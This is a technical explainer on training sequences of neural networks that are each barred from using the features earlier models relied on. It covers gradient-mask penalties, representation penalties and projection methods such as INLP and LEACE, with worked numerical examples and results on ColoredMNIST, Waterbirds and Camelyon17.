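# Training a sequence of models, each kept from using the features earlier ones relied on

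## Why one training run finds one explanation, and what retraining under restrictions does

Training a neural network to classify labelled examples means adjusting its weights until its outputs match the labels. Often several rules would fit the examples equally well, but a single training run usually produces a network that follows one and makes little use of the others. Since 2017, researchers have developed procedures for finding the other rules. They train a model, work out what it relied on, restrict the use of that, and train again on the same data. This produces a set of models that reach their answers in different ways or, in some versions, one network that contains all the rules found.

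### Two rules that fit the same data

Ross, Hughes and Doshi-Velez (2017), in *Right for the Right Reasons*, built a small data set to show the problem. Each image is a five-by-five grid of pixels in four possible colours. In class 1, the four corner pixels share a colour, and the three middle pixels of the top row are all different colours. In class 2, neither condition holds. A classifier can look only at the corners, or only at the top row, and be right every time. When Ross and colleagues retrained the network from different random weights, it consistently learned the corner rule.

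Its accuracy does not reveal this. The two rules agree on every image made the way the training images were, so a larger test set of the same kind would not reveal it either. Only images on which the rules conflict can distinguish them, such as one with matching corners and a repeated colour in the top row. Such images are out-of-distribution (OOD) data, meaning they come from a different distribution than the training data. A feature is any property of the input that helps predict the label, so the corners and the top row are two features.

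Geirhos, Jacobsen and colleagues (2020) give a similar case in *Shortcut Learning in Deep Neural Networks*, using pictures of stars and moons. Shape separates the two classes, but so do the number of white pixels and the position of the object, because the stars in the training pictures were always in the top right or bottom left. A standard network learned position, and its accuracy fell to chance when the objects were moved. Position was a shortcut (also called a spurious feature), which is a feature that predicts the label in the training data but not where the model will be used. Whether a feature is a shortcut therefore depends on something outside the training data. As Geirhos and colleagues point out, a network cannot infer from the pictures alone that shape is the intended rule.

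### Finding out what a network relied on

If the candidate features are known, scrambling them can show which ones a model uses. Shah, Tamuly and colleagues (2020), in *The Pitfalls of Simplicity Bias in Neural Networks*, replace one part of each input with the same part of another randomly chosen example, so that it carries no information about the label. If a two-class model's accuracy drops to 50%, the model depended on that part, and if its accuracy doesn't change, the model didn't use it.

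The input gradient needs no such list. It is the derivative of a model's output with respect to each input component, and it shows what the output is locally sensitive to. Take a model with two inputs that are always equal in training, both +1 for one class and both −1 for the other. The model's output is p = σ(w₁x₁ + w₂x₂), where σ(z) = 1/(1 + e⁻ᶻ) turns a score into a probability. The input gradient is then (w₁p(1 − p), w₂p(1 − p)). Three settings of the weights give identical outputs on all the training data:

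| Weights (w₁, w₂) | Output at (1, 1) | Input gradient at (1, 1) | Output at (1, −1) |
|---|---|---|---|
| (4, 0) | 0.982 | (0.071, 0) | 0.982 |
| (0, 4) | 0.982 | (0, 0.071) | 0.018 |
| (2, 2) | 0.982 | (0.035, 0.035) | 0.5 |

The gradient at a training point differs among the three, so no OOD example is needed to tell them apart. One weakness, which Ross and colleagues acknowledge, is that the gradient can shrink to almost nothing far from the decision boundary. With weights (10, 0), the first component of the gradient at (1, 1) is only about 0.0005, although the model still depends entirely on x₁.

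### Why training settles on the easy rule

Ordinary training, or empirical risk minimisation (ERM), minimises average error on the training data and has no term for diversity or robustness. Once a model has learned one rule that works, further training does little to teach it another. *From the Loss Landscape to Diverse Feature Learning in Neural Networks* (Yunis, 2026) explains this by noting that examples the network already gets right contribute very little to the gradient. In the two-input model, with the usual logarithmic loss, the gradient for each weight is proportional to the gap between output and label. That gap falls from 0.5 at the start to 0.018 once w₁ reaches 4, which makes the gradient for w₂ about 28 times smaller.

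If both inputs were equally easy to use, the two weights would grow together and end near (2, 2). But if x₂ represents a feature the network must build over several layers, such as a shape, the network learns to use x₁ first, and learning x₂ then does little to reduce the loss further. This tendency of gradient training to rely on the easiest predictive feature and neglect harder ones is called simplicity bias.

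Shah and colleagues showed how strong this bias can be. They call one feature simpler than another if a decision boundary needs fewer straight pieces to use it. Each image in their MNIST-CIFAR data stacks a handwritten digit on a small photograph, with zeros always paired with cars and ones with trucks. Four standard image networks reached 100% accuracy from the digit alone, and scrambling the photographs had no effect on them. Yet GoogLeNet, one of the four, scored 95.4% when it had only the photographs to learn from. In their synthetic data, networks used only the simplest feature even when it predicted 95% of labels and each more complex feature predicted 100%.

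The whole approach depends on a result from the same experiments. When Shah and colleagues deleted the easiest feature from the synthetic data, the same kind of network, trained on the same number of examples, learned the harder features and reached 100% accuracy.

LaBonte and Muthukumar (2026) have since proved part of this in *SGD Provably Prioritizes a Shortcut Spurious Feature in the XOR Model*. They analyse a two-layer network trained on data where the label depends on whether two inputs differ, but a third input agrees with the label in almost every example. They prove that the network learns the third input first, exponentially fast, and that its growing reliance on this shortcut then suppresses the true rule. Accuracy tends to 100% on examples where the shortcut holds and to 0% where it fails, even with enough data to learn the true rule in isolation. The proof assumes that exceptions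 to the shortcut become vanishingly rare as the number of inputs grows. They also have preliminary evidence that, when the share of exceptions stays constant, the network eventually learns the true rule and keeps the shortcut in a separate group of neurons. So a single run has a strong tendency to find only one explanation when a shortcut is nearly perfect, but this isn't guaranteed.

How much more data helps depends on those exceptions. In *A Compression Perspective on Simplicity Bias*, Marty, Elmoznino and colleagues (2026) treat learning as compression, which means minimizing the bits needed to describe the rule plus the bits needed to encode the labels given the rule. On a small data set, a short rule with some exceptions gives the smallest total. As the data set grows, the exceptions take up more bits, until a longer, more accurate rule gives a smaller total. By the same reasoning, a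 shortcut with no exceptions in the training data never takes up these extra bits, however much data there is. In their account, more data can also do harm by making complicated but unreliable cues worth learning.

Simplicity bias can also be useful. *A Modern Look at Simplicity Bias in Image Classification Tasks* (2025) reviews earlier work, much of which links the bias to networks' ability to generalise at all. We should therefore expect a procedure that pushes against it to produce some worse rules along with the better ones.

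### The loop

The obvious remedy is to train several networks from different random starts and combine them. A set of models used together in this way is an ensemble. On their own data sets Shah and colleagues found that it does not solve the problem, because every member has the same bias and the ensemble as a whole still makes no use of the harder features. The alternative is to make each new model's task different from the last one's:

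1. Train a model in the ordinary way.
2. Record what it relied on.
3. Forbid the use of that, by a penalty or by removing it.
4. Train a new model on the same labels under the restriction, with the earlier models frozen.
5. Test whether the new model is accurate on held-out data and whether it relies on something new.
6. Go back to step 2, adding to the restrictions each time, until no further accurate model turns up.
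7. Use the set.

One pass is a round, and training models one after another like this is sequential training. The point at which no accurate predictor remains that avoids every forbidden feature is exhaustion. Where the restriction takes the form of a penalty, round k minimises

average training error + λ × (reuse of what models 1 to k − 1 relied on),

with λ setting how strictly the ban applies.

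Methods differ mostly in step 2. Ross and colleagues' find-another-explanation procedure records where input gradients were large. *Agree to Disagree* (Pagliardini, Jaggi and colleagues, 2022) uses the earlier model's predictions on unlabelled OOD data. The rich feature construction algorithm, or Bonsai, from *Rich Feature Construction for the Optimization-Generalization Dilemma* (Zhang, Lopez-Paz and Bottou, 2022), records which examples earlier models got right and wrong.

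A recent experiment by Yunis shows how the loop can work and how it can fail. He trained a small network on MNIST-CIFAR, took the three strongest directions in each of its weight matrices, barred the next network from using them, and repeated this over many rounds. To see what each network relied on, he replaced either the digits or the photographs with ones from the opposite class. In early rounds, swapping the digits produced nearly 100% errors and swapping the photographs changed nothing. In late rounds, swapping the photographs produced errors of 60% or more, so the networks had come to depend on the photographs, which ordinary training neglects. However, error on fresh examples rose, even though training error stayed near zero throughout.

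On larger image networks, the same method gained almost nothing. Yunis froze ten trained networks and fitted a simple linear classifier on their combined internal features for a new task. Accuracy was 30.4% for networks from the loop and 29.8% for ten ordinary networks from random starts. A single network four times as wide reached 25.1%, so random restarts do bring some diversity at this scale. His explanation is that a network can satisfy the ban by storing the same feature in rearranged weights. This is possible because the ban applies to the record, which is only a stand-in for the feature.

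### What people want from the set

The most common aim is to get a model that avoids the shortcut. If the first model uses colour and the second uses shape, and only shape still predicts the label in a new setting, the second model is the better choice there. Choosing it requires either knowing that shape is the reliable feature or having labelled data from that setting.

Ross and colleagues propose showing the finished models to a domain expert, who picks the one with the best reasons for its predictions. They also propose that examples on which the models disagree be labelled or reviewed first, and suggest using the number of accurate models as a rough measure of how redundant the data set is. Zhang and colleagues instead want a network that contains many features, as a better starting point for later training that must select among them.

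All of these matter most when a system may have learned a different rule from the intended one and its test scores cannot reveal this. Ross and colleagues cite a model, meant to help prioritise care for pneumonia patients, that had learned to treat asthma as a sign of lower risk because asthma patients in the data had received better care and done well. Geirhos and colleagues describe a pneumonia detector that recognised which hospital an X-ray came from, for example by a metal token visible on the scan, and combined that with the hospital's pneumonia rate. Language models can fail in the same way. *Consistency Training Can Entrench Misalignment* (2026) reports an experiment with 4,038 restaurant reviews, filtered so that every positive review mentioned the ambiance and no negative one did. The language model trained on them learned to predict a positive review whenever ambiance came up.

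### The two test beds that recur

ColoredMNIST is a coloured version of the MNIST handwritten digits, and two quite different tasks go by that name.

The noisy two-class version comes from *Invariant Risk Minimization* (2019). Digits 0 to 4 get one label and digits 5 to 9 the other, then a random 25% of labels are flipped, so shape matches the label 75% of the time. Colour, red or green, matches the label 80% of the time in one training set, 90% in the other, and only 10% in the test set. A model that used colour alone would average 85% accuracy in training and 10% at test.

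Pagliardini and colleagues use the ten-class version, in which each digit is its own class and has its own colour. Colour and shape both predict the label perfectly in training, but the colours are random at test time.

| | Noisy two-class | Ten-class |
|---|---|---|
| Shape matches label in training | 75% | 100% |
| Colour matches label in training | 80% and 90% | 100% |
| Colour at test | reversed | random |
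| Accuracy of guessing | 50% | 10% |
| Ordinary training, test accuracy | 17.1% | 12.3% |

The two scores in the last row mean different things. In the ten-class task, 12.3% is close to guessing, while 17.1% in the two-class task is far below it, because the model relies on colour, whose correlation with the label is now reversed. The tasks also test different abilities. In the noisy two-class task, colour is the better predictor in training, so even a learner with no simplicity bias would choose it, and a method has to give up training accuracy to use shape. No method can be expected to exceed 75% on this task using shape alone. In the ten-class task, both features predict the label perfectly in training, so a second model can learn the harder one without losing training accuracy.

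Camelyon17 is a medical task with no planted shortcut. The version in common use comes from *WILDS* (2020), a collection of data sets with realistic shifts between training and use. Given a patch of lymph node tissue, 96 by 96 pixels, the model must predict whether the central 32 by 32 pixels contain tumour. Three hospitals supply 302,436 training patches, a fourth supplies 34,904 for validation, and a fifth supplies 85,054 for the final test. The main difference between hospitals is probably how they stain their slides. Another 33,560 patches serve as an in-distribution check, but they come from the same 30 slides as the training patches (*Accuracy on the Line*, 2021), so a high score on them is weak evidence.

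In *Transfer Calibrated Prediction Powered Inference* (2026), an ordinary network scores 96.6% on that check, but 78.7% and 67.3% at the two unseen hospitals. The result also varies a lot with the random seed. Over five seeds, Zhang and colleagues got an average of 66.6% at the test hospital from ordinary training, with a standard deviation of 9.8 points. Pagliardini and colleagues report 80.3% for their ordinary baseline. These baselines differ by almost 14 points even though neither forbids any features, so a gain on Camelyon17 means little unless it is measured against the baseline from the same set of experiments.

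## Penalising the inputs that earlier models relied on

The find-another-explanation procedure of Ross and colleagues uses input gradients to identify which parts of the input the last model was sensitive to. It then trains the next model with a loss that penalises input gradients on those same parts.

### The loss and the mask

Ross and colleagues first designed the loss for cases where an expert knows which inputs a model should ignore. The expert records this in a table A, with one row for each training example and one column for each input component, such as a pixel. An entry is 1 if the model should ignore that component in that example, and 0 otherwise. Training then minimises

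prediction loss + λ₁ × Σ (A × g)² + λ₂ × Σ θ².

The prediction loss is the cross-entropy, which is the negative logarithm of the probability that the model gives to the correct class, summed over the examples. The gradient g is the derivative of the sum of all the classes' log-probabilities with respect to each input component. The middle sum runs over every example and component, but only entries marked 1 contribute. The last term keeps the network's weights θ small.

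Ross and colleagues decided against rewarding large gradients on relevant inputs because a good model can have small gradients there when an example is far from the decision boundary, and nobody knows in advance how large they should be. They penalised the marked inputs rather than deleting them because even an expert's marks may be imprecise, and deletion would then remove useful information along with the shortcut. Each example has its own row of marks because, in a nonlinear model, an input may matter in some examples and be irrelevant in others.

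Find-another-explanation fills in the table A without an expert. The first model trains with A set to zero everywhere, so the middle term has no effect. The procedure then computes the gradient of this model's predicted probabilities at every training example and divides the magnitude of each component by the largest magnitude in that example. It sets the entry in A to 1 wherever this ratio is at least a cutoff c. The second model trains with the resulting mask. For the third model, the procedure computes a mask from the second model's gradients in the same way and takes the union of the two masks, so entries already set to 1 stay at 1 for later models.

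Ross and colleagues often used c = 0.67, which tended to keep 2 to 5% of the components. λ₁ is harder to set, because the usual method of picking the value with the best validation accuracy favours a model that uses the shortcut if the validation data contain the same shortcut as the training data. Ross and colleagues recommend raising λ₁ until the middle term is about as large as the prediction loss. In their tests this gave the highest accuracy on data without the shortcut, and being off by a factor of ten made little difference. They used 1,000 in most experiments. If λ₁ is far too high, the prediction loss becomes negligible and the model does no better than guessing.

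The penalty also slows training, because gradient descent on a loss that contains gradients requires second derivatives. In Ross and Doshi-Velez (2017), *Improving the Adversarial Robustness and Interpretability of Deep Neural Networks*, a related penalty on all input gradients slightly more than doubled the training time per batch.

### One round in numbers

Suppose the first model's gradient at one training example is (4, 3, 0.5). Dividing by the largest component gives ratios of 1, 0.75 and 0.125. With c = 0.67, the first two inputs enter the mask and the third is not penalised.

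Let the next model be a two-class logistic model with weights w, which gives probability p to one class and 1 − p to the other. The gradient of log p is (1 − p)w and the gradient of log(1 − p) is −pw, so their sum is

g = (1 − 2p)w.

For this example, the penalty is therefore λ₁(1 − 2p)²(w₁² + w₂²). If p = 0.9, the factor (1 − 2p)² is 0.64. A model that repeats the old pattern, with weights (4, 3, 0.5), has a penalty of 0.64 × 25λ₁ = 16λ₁. A model with weights (0.4, 0.3, 5) has a penalty of 0.64 × 0.25λ₁ = 0.16λ₁, because the penalty doesn't include the third weight.

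The factor 1 − 2p makes the penalty depend on how confident the model is. The gradient of the probability itself, which is p(1 − p)w and which the procedure uses to build the mask, varies in the opposite direction:

| Predicted probability p | Size of the penalised gradient | Size of the probability gradient |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5 (on the decision boundary) | 0 | 0.25 × w |
| 0.9 | 0.8 × w | 0.09 × w |
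| 0.99 | 0.98 × w | 0.0099 × w |

The penalty is zero on the decision boundary, however large the weights are, but far from the boundary it applies to almost the full weights. This largely fixes the weakness seen earlier in the model with weights (10, 0), where the probability gradient almost vanished, because the penalised gradient there is about 10. The mask still works there too, at least in a logistic model, because the factor p(1 − p) shrinks every component of the gradient equally and leaves their ratios unchanged.

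A soft penalty can remove most of a model's confidence in a forbidden rule without reducing its accuracy. Suppose a model has a single input, equal to +1 for one class and −1 for the other, and the mask includes that input. With λ₁ = 1,000, and leaving out the small λ₂ term, the loss is lowest at a weight of about 0.08, which gives p ≈ 0.52 for the correct class. The model is barely confident, yet it picks the right class every time. High accuracy alone therefore doesn't show that a later model has found a new rule, so we also need to check which inputs it is sensitive to.

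### Four experiments

All four experiments used a small network with two hidden layers of 50 and 30 units. Ross and colleagues began with Toy Color, their five-by-five images with a corner rule and a top-row rule. When they masked the corners by hand, the network switched from the corner rule to the top-row rule. The switch required masks on about 1,000 examples, or 5% of the data, although 50 were enough if every training batch included some masked examples. Over a wide range of intermediate settings, the network used a mix of the two rules.

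Find-another-explanation produced the same switch without a hand-made mask. The first model used the corners and the second used the top row. For the third model, Ross and colleagues raised λ₁ to 1,000,000. The model's gradients were noisy and its accuracy was no better than chance, as expected if the images contain only two rules. They warn that a penalty this large may make the accuracy misleading, and they give more weight to the absence of a new explanation, which is one of their signs that the search is over.

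The second rule also needed more data. Four corners can match in only four ways, one for each colour, while three top-row pixels can all differ in 24 ways. With few training examples, masking the corners made the network less accurate than it was without the mask. A later round may therefore fail because the data set is too small to learn the remaining rule from, even if that rule is valid.

The second data set, Iris-Cancer, combines two unrelated classification tasks. Each of its 100 examples pairs four measurements of an iris flower with 30 measurements from a breast tumour, so that either group of measurements predicts the label. The first model averaged 92% test accuracy over 350 random splits, but only 81% when Ross and colleagues removed the flower measurements from the test set. It therefore relied heavily on the flowers. In later rounds, gradients on the flower measurements shrank,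 although nothing in the procedure had marked those measurements as misleading. Training accuracy fell, and accuracy on the test set without flowers rose.

Decoy MNIST adds a four-by-four grey square to a random corner of each handwritten digit. The shade of the square encodes the digit in training and is random at test time. Ordinary training gave 99.6% accuracy on the training set and 55% on the test set, compared with 96% for the same network on unmodified test digits. One further round of find-another-explanation recovered that baseline. The separate mask for each example was useful because the square could be in any corner.

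In later rounds the gradients spread out along the strokes of the digits, but by the last round the network had begun to use the grey squares again in some cases, probably because the mask keeps growing. As more of the digit's pixels enter the mask, using the digit also raises the loss, so the penalty steers the network away from the square less strongly. In the extreme case, the mask covers every input and no longer favours one rule over another. *Training Machine Learning Models by Regularizing their Explanations* (Ross, 2018) gives an example in which this can happen after a single round.

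In the fourth experiment, the network classified real posts as coming from either an atheism or a Christianity discussion group, using 5,000 word-frequency inputs. The first model was 94% accurate. The most influential words changed from round to round and mostly still made sense. Training accuracy mostly stayed high, but test accuracy was unstable. With thousands of words to choose from, many combinations can fit the training posts, and some of them won't work on new posts.

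In the two clearest successes on shifted test data, the shortcut occupied its own input components, so a mask could cover the grey square or the four flower measurements without covering anything else. In ColoredMNIST, a digit's colour and shape come from the same pixels, so a mask over pixels will tend to cover both.

### When a small gradient is misleading

A logistic model has the same weights everywhere, so a small gradient at the training examples means it hardly uses the input. But a network with hidden layers can have a small gradient at every training example and still depend completely on the input. Suppose its score is 4 × tanh(10x₁), where x₁ is +1 or −1 in the training data. The score is almost exactly 4 for one class and −4 for the other, which gives the correct class a probability of 0.982. The curve is nearly flat at both points and rises steeply between them. At x₁ = 1 the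 gradient of the score is about 0.0000003, so the penalty is negligible even with λ₁ = 1,000.

Ghitu, Wicker and Piratla (2025), in *Model Guidance via Robust Feature Attribution*, address a problem with optimising the gradient at a single point. They point out that even small networks can have gradients that change drastically under imperceptible changes to the input. The original loss can compensate by regularising the weights heavily, since small weights make such sharp changes harder to produce. But this smooths the whole network, which also makes the useful features harder to learn.

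Their alternative penalises the largest masked gradient in a neighbourhood of each training example. The neighbourhood extends only along the masked components, so it can be fairly wide without affecting the rest of the input. In the tanh example, it would have to reach most of the way from 1 to 0 to detect the jump. Finding the exact maximum is intractable for a neural network, so Ghitu and colleagues approximate it in three ways: random sampling, gradient-based search and computing an upper bound. On tests that included Decoy MNIST and several real data sets, their method improved accuracy by an average of about six percentage points over the best earlier methods, and masks on 20% of the training examples were enough. However, they supplied the masks rather than inferring them from an earlier model.

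In *Saliency is a Possible Red Herring When Diagnosing Poor Generalization*, Viviano and colleagues (2019) reviewed the work that followed the 2017 loss and found generally small accuracy gains on real data and much larger ones on synthetic data.

Dembinsky, Lucieri and Dengel (2026, *Right for the Wrong Reasons?*) separate the change in a model's gradients from the change in its behaviour. They trained models to classify pictures of clothing pasted onto photographic backgrounds, and added one of three shortcuts: a coloured square in the corner, a background that matched the class, or a colour cast over the whole image. They knew exactly which pixels belonged to the clothing, and they compared penalties that push gradients onto those pixels with methods that mask parts of the training images.

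The gradient penalties raised the average score for how well the explanations matched the clothing by up to 14 percentage points. But they raised average accuracy with the shortcut randomised by at most 1.6 points, while masking the images raised it by up to 4.8 points. This was although Dembinsky and colleagues chose the strength of each penalty by accuracy on that same randomised test, which should favour the penalties.

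This matters for find-another-explanation because its mask is only a guess based on an earlier model's gradients. If a penalty with a perfect mask can improve the gradients without changing behaviour much, new gradients in a later round don't establish that the model uses a new feature. Scrambling the suspected feature, as Shah and colleagues did, is a better check.

### Penalties on learned representations

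A network's layers successively turn raw inputs into features such as edges, textures or parts of objects. A penalty can apply to these learned features, called the network's representation, instead of to the pixels. It can then target colour and shape separately, even when they occupy the same pixels.

Wald, Ulrich and colleagues (2023) used an early version of this method in *Exploring new ways*. They trained up to five image networks in sequence, freezing each one after training. While training each new network, they also trained a linear map to predict its features at a chosen layer from those of all the earlier networks. The more accurate the prediction, the higher the new network's loss. They needed a learned map because two networks can hold the same features in a different order or combination, and a direct comparison would miss the match.

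The features at the chosen layer became very different, but the predictions changed much less. On CIFAR-10, a set of small photographs in ten classes, five ordinary networks combined reached 95.94% accuracy, and the best sequences reached about 96.1%. Wald and colleagues also measured how often two networks err on the same images, beyond what their accuracies alone would produce. This measure was about 52% for ordinary networks and fell by 3 to 7 points under the penalty. In most settings, the reduction shrank as the sequence grew.

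The same idea works somewhat better on time series, such as sensor readings or heart recordings. Abdullayev, Devanne and colleagues (2026), in *Enhancing Time Series Classification with Diversity-Driven Neural Network Ensembles*, trained sequences of two to five small convolutional networks on each of 128 data sets. Each network after the first minimised

α × prediction loss + (1 − α) × feature overlap,

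with α = 0.5. The overlap is the cosine similarity between the outputs of the last convolutional layer in the new network and in an earlier one, regardless of sign, averaged over all the earlier networks. Cosine similarity is 1 when two sets of features point in the same direction and 0 when they are at right angles.

Abdullayev and colleagues chose this penalty after considering two alternatives. The first was to make each new network concentrate on examples that another network got wrong, but on most of the data sets a single network already reached 100% training accuracy, so there were hardly any errors to use. The second was to push apart the networks' convolutional filters, the weights that detect patterns. The filters did become different, but the features they produced stayed similar, as Yunis suspected had happened in his larger networks. Abdullayev and colleagues also chose not to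 penalise the early layers, reasoning that these learn general features that every network needs.

They compared each sequence with an ordinary ensemble that used the same random starting points:

| Number of networks | Effect of the penalty |
|---|---|
| 2 | Marginal improvement over two ordinary networks |
| 3 | No significant difference from five ordinary networks |
| 4 | Significantly better than four ordinary networks, and no significant difference from five |
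| 5 | The fifth network's filters resembled those of the second |

The sequence of four had the highest average accuracy of these ensembles, at 84.96%. In practice, the method therefore saved about one network, and MultiROCKET, a different kind of method, was still significantly more accurate. Abdullayev and colleagues think the gain with two networks was small because two ordinary networks already differ somewhat, and that the fifth network had little left to learn because the earlier ones already used the most useful features.

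By a separate statistical measure, the second network's features were further from the first network's than an ordinary network's were in 90 of the 128 data sets, and closer in 32. But the two networks may still use the same properties of the input, because a network could lower its cosine similarity by detecting the same pattern a few time steps later. The test series also came from the same source as the training series, so these accuracy scores can't be used to tell whether any network avoided a shortcut.

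In *Diverse Prototypical Ensembles Improve Robustness to Subpopulation Shift* (2025), To, Wilson and colleagues did test this. They trained one network in the ordinary way, froze it, and replaced only its final classifier. Each new classifier stores a typical point in the network's feature space, or prototype, for each class and assigns an image to the class with the nearest prototype. They trained 15 such classifiers in sequence, freezing the earlier ones and penalising each new prototype for pointing in a similar direction to the earlier prototypes of the same class. They also trained each classifier on a different random subset of held-out data.

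One test was Waterbirds, a set of images in which waterbirds usually appear against water and landbirds against land. The standard score is worst-group accuracy, the accuracy on the worst of the four combinations of bird and background. It rose from 77.9% under ordinary training to 94.1%. Most of this gain probably doesn't come from the sequence. Averaged over four data sets, 15 prototypes per class beat a single prototype by only 3.7%, and using 25 or 40 gave no further gain. With a weaker starting network, the full method reached 91.0% on Waterbirds, while retraining the last layer on held-out data reached 89.0%.

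The penalty seems to help. In experiments by To and colleagues, improvement soon stopped when every classifier got the same data. Random subsets of the data worked better, and random subsets with the penalty worked best. But all 15 classifiers read the features of one frozen network, so they can't recover anything that network failed to represent.

If the whole network keeps training, it can represent new features, but it can also move a forbidden one. Fel, Kowal and colleagues (2026), in *Shaping & Monitoring Models through their Internal Representations*, observed this in a harder version of Waterbirds, where every training image of a waterbird had a water background and every landbird a land background. They showed the network each of 64 birds on both backgrounds, and the average difference between the two sets of representations gave them a direction v that stands for the background.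 Their simplest penalty is the squared derivative of the class score along v. It has the same form as Ross and colleagues' penalty, with a learned direction in place of a pixel.

Worst-group accuracy was 51.6% with ordinary training and between 93% and 97.7% with several variants of the penalty on the network's last layer. When v stayed fixed, however, the network gradually moved the background information to another direction, where the penalty no longer applied. Fel and colleagues therefore recomputed v during training, normally every 100 steps. Recomputing it every 50 steps was frequent enough to follow this change, and worst-group accuracy rose from about 85% to 95%. A sequential procedure that records what an earlier model relied on but never updates that record could fail in the same way.

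The choice of direction also mattered. In a frozen network, using the average difference as the direction gave a worst-group accuracy of about 90%, while a direction chosen for how well it detected the background gave only about 80%. A direction that detects a feature accurately can therefore still work poorly for keeping a model from using that feature.

In the Waterbirds experiment, people had to name the background as the shortcut. Fel and colleagues tried to automate this step for the task of detecting a collapsed lung on chest X-rays. They picked training images so that every patient with the condition had a chest drain and nobody else did. They then took the 120 features from the network's representation that best separated the two classes, and used a language model to score how likely each was to be something other than evidence of the disease. The language model had no labels for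 the drains. The features it scored highest included drains, heart-monitor leads and text printed on the image.

In several variants of the method, penalising reliance on these features raised worst-group accuracy from 33.3% to at least 56.0%, the level the same classifier reached on balanced data. Each test group had only 25 patients, so differences of a few points mean little. The language model used medical knowledge to decide which features to forbid. Find-another-explanation uses no such knowledge and forbids whatever the last model used, even if that was the right feature.

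## Removing a used feature from the data before training again

Deleting a feature and training the next model on what remains is stricter than using a gradient penalty, which discourages a model from using the feature but leaves it in the data. Deletion is easiest in a network's representation, where a feature may correspond to a single direction that simple algebra can remove.

### Iterative nullspace projection

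Ravfogel, Elazar and colleagues (2020), in *Null It Out*, introduced iterative nullspace projection (INLP) as a way to remove a property, such as gender, from vectors that represent words or texts. The network that produced the vectors stays frozen. For a property with two classes, each round works as follows:

1. Train a linear classifier to predict the property. Its weights form a vector w, and it scores an input x by w · x.
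2. Replace every x with Px, where P = I − ww′/|w|². Here I is the identity matrix, w′ is w written as a row, and |w| is its length.
3. Train a new classifier on the projected vectors and repeat, until accuracy is no better than always guessing the most common class.

The projection subtracts the part of x that lies along w. Since w · Px = 0 for every x, the old classifier gives all inputs the same score. Ravfogel and colleagues prove that, for a convex loss and weights that start at zero, each new w is perpendicular to all earlier ones. They also show that one round changes the distance between two vectors by at most the difference between their components along w.

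INLP was designed to erase a property, but it also produces a sequence of predictors. If the property is the task label, each round yields a new linear classifier that can't use any direction the earlier ones used.

In their first experiment, Ravfogel and colleagues used GloVe vectors, which represent words by how they occur in text. They labelled 7,500 words as male-biased and 7,500 as female-biased by their position along the direction from "she" to "he". A linear classifier initially separated the two groups with 100% accuracy. Accuracy fell to 54.4% after ten rounds and 49.3% after 35. Removing ten hand-picked directions instead, such as the difference between "woman" and "man", left accuracy at 80.7%.

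Ravfogel and colleagues used many more rounds on a data set of 393,423 short biographies, where the task was to predict a person's profession without using gender. They ran 100 rounds on word counts, 150 on summed word vectors and 300 on vectors from the language model BERT. With BERT, the typical difference between men and women in how often the classifier predicted their profession correctly fell from 0.184 to 0.095. Accuracy also fell, from 80.9% to 75.2%.

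Removal reduces accuracy more when the unwanted property is strongly correlated with the label. Ravfogel and colleagues tested this by predicting the sentiment of tweets in two dialects of English. When both dialects were equally common in each sentiment class, removing dialect with INLP reduced accuracy only from 76% to 75%. When 80% of happy tweets were in one dialect and 80% of sad tweets in the other, accuracy fell from 84% to 67%. Some of that loss is intended, because the original classifier had used dialect to predict sentiment. But 67% is well below the 76% reached when dialect was uncorrelated with sentiment, so the projection probably removed useful information too.

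The problem is worse when the shortcut perfectly predicts the label. If every waterbird in the training images appears against water, a classifier trained to detect the background can do so using features of the bird. Projecting out the classifier's direction might then remove those features from the data.

### Why the number of rounds depends on the removal rule

Suppose each vector has two components, x₁ and x₂. One class has its mean at (1, 1) and the other at (−1, −1). Within each class the components are independent and normally distributed, with variance 1 for x₁ and 4 for x₂.

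The best linear classifier gives more weight to the less noisy component. Each weight is the component's mean divided by its variance, which gives (1, ¼), or equivalently w = (4, 1). The classifier's accuracy is Φ(√(1 + ¼)) = Φ(1.118) ≈ 86.8%, where Φ(t) is the probability that a standard normal variable is below t.

After INLP removes this direction, only the position along (1, −4) remains. The class means lie 0.73 on either side of zero along that direction, and the standard deviation is 1.96. A second classifier therefore has an accuracy of Φ(0.73/1.96) ≈ 64.5%, and INLP needs a second round to remove the direction that classifier used.

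This second classifier relies mostly on x₂, so it is a new predictor, but the removal has made it less accurate than a classifier that used x₂ alone on the original data, which would score Φ(½) ≈ 69.1%. This happens because the first classifier used a little of x₂ as well as x₁, so after the projection no classifier can use x₂ separately from x₁.

Suppose we instead remove the direction of the difference between the class means, (1, 1). Only the position along (1, −1) remains, and both classes have mean 0 and variance 2.5 there. The two distributions are identical, so one step removes all the signal. The number of rounds depends on the removal rule as well as on the data. If x₁ and x₂ had the same variance, the best classifier would point along the mean difference, and INLP would also finish in one round.

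Haghighatkhah, Fokkens and colleagues (2022), in *Better Hit the Nail on the Head than Beat around the Bush*, found the same contrast on the GloVe vectors. One projection along the mean difference reduced the accuracy of a linear gender classifier to 50.6%, while INLP needed 14 rounds to get that low. The full 35 rounds of INLP also disturbed the vectors more. When the three nearest neighbours of 40 random words were compared before and after, INLP had changed 43 of the 120 neighbours and the single projection had changed 8.

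Some of INLP's apparent benefits had little to do with gender. INLP had raised the correlation between the vectors and human judgements of word similarity from 0.373 to 0.489. Haghighatkhah and colleagues reached 0.478 on average by following their single projection with 34 projections along random directions, and they conclude that the improvement came from reducing the number of dimensions. Their own method can be less effective when a few extreme points shift a class mean.

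### Erasing a property in one step

The mean difference works because of a general theorem in *LEACE* (Belrose et al., 2023). No linear classifier can do better than a constant guess if, and only if, all classes have the same mean vector. Equal means are enough because a linear classifier's average score over a class is its score at the class mean, so all classes get the same average score. With a convex loss, such as the usual logarithmic one, varying the scores around that average can't reduce the expected loss.

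Many transformations make the means equal. Belrose and colleagues derive a formula, least-squares concept erasure (LEACE), for the one that moves the vectors least, measured by average squared distance. It rescales the data so that every direction has equal variance, removes the directions correlated with the property, and reverses the rescaling. In the Gaussian example, with equally common classes, it sends

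(x₁, x₂) to (0.2(x₁ − x₂), −0.8(x₁ − x₂)).

LEACE moves both class means to (0, 0). Like one round of INLP, it puts every point on the line along (1, −4). INLP moves each point to that line by the shortest route, which leaves the means apart, whereas LEACE moves each point parallel to the difference between the class means, which brings them together.

| Removal in the Gaussian example | Best linear accuracy afterwards | Mean squared change |
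|---|---|---|
| One round of INLP | 64.5% | 2.6 |
| Two rounds of INLP | 50% | 7.0 (everything) |
| Mean difference | 50% | 4.5 |
| LEACE | 50% | 3.6 |

The difference in the number of dimensions deleted is larger in real networks. Belrose and colleagues used LEACE and INLP to remove information about 18 parts of speech from BERT's vectors. LEACE deleted 17 dimensions. Twenty rounds of INLP deleted 360, and a linear classifier could still do better than always guessing the most common part of speech.

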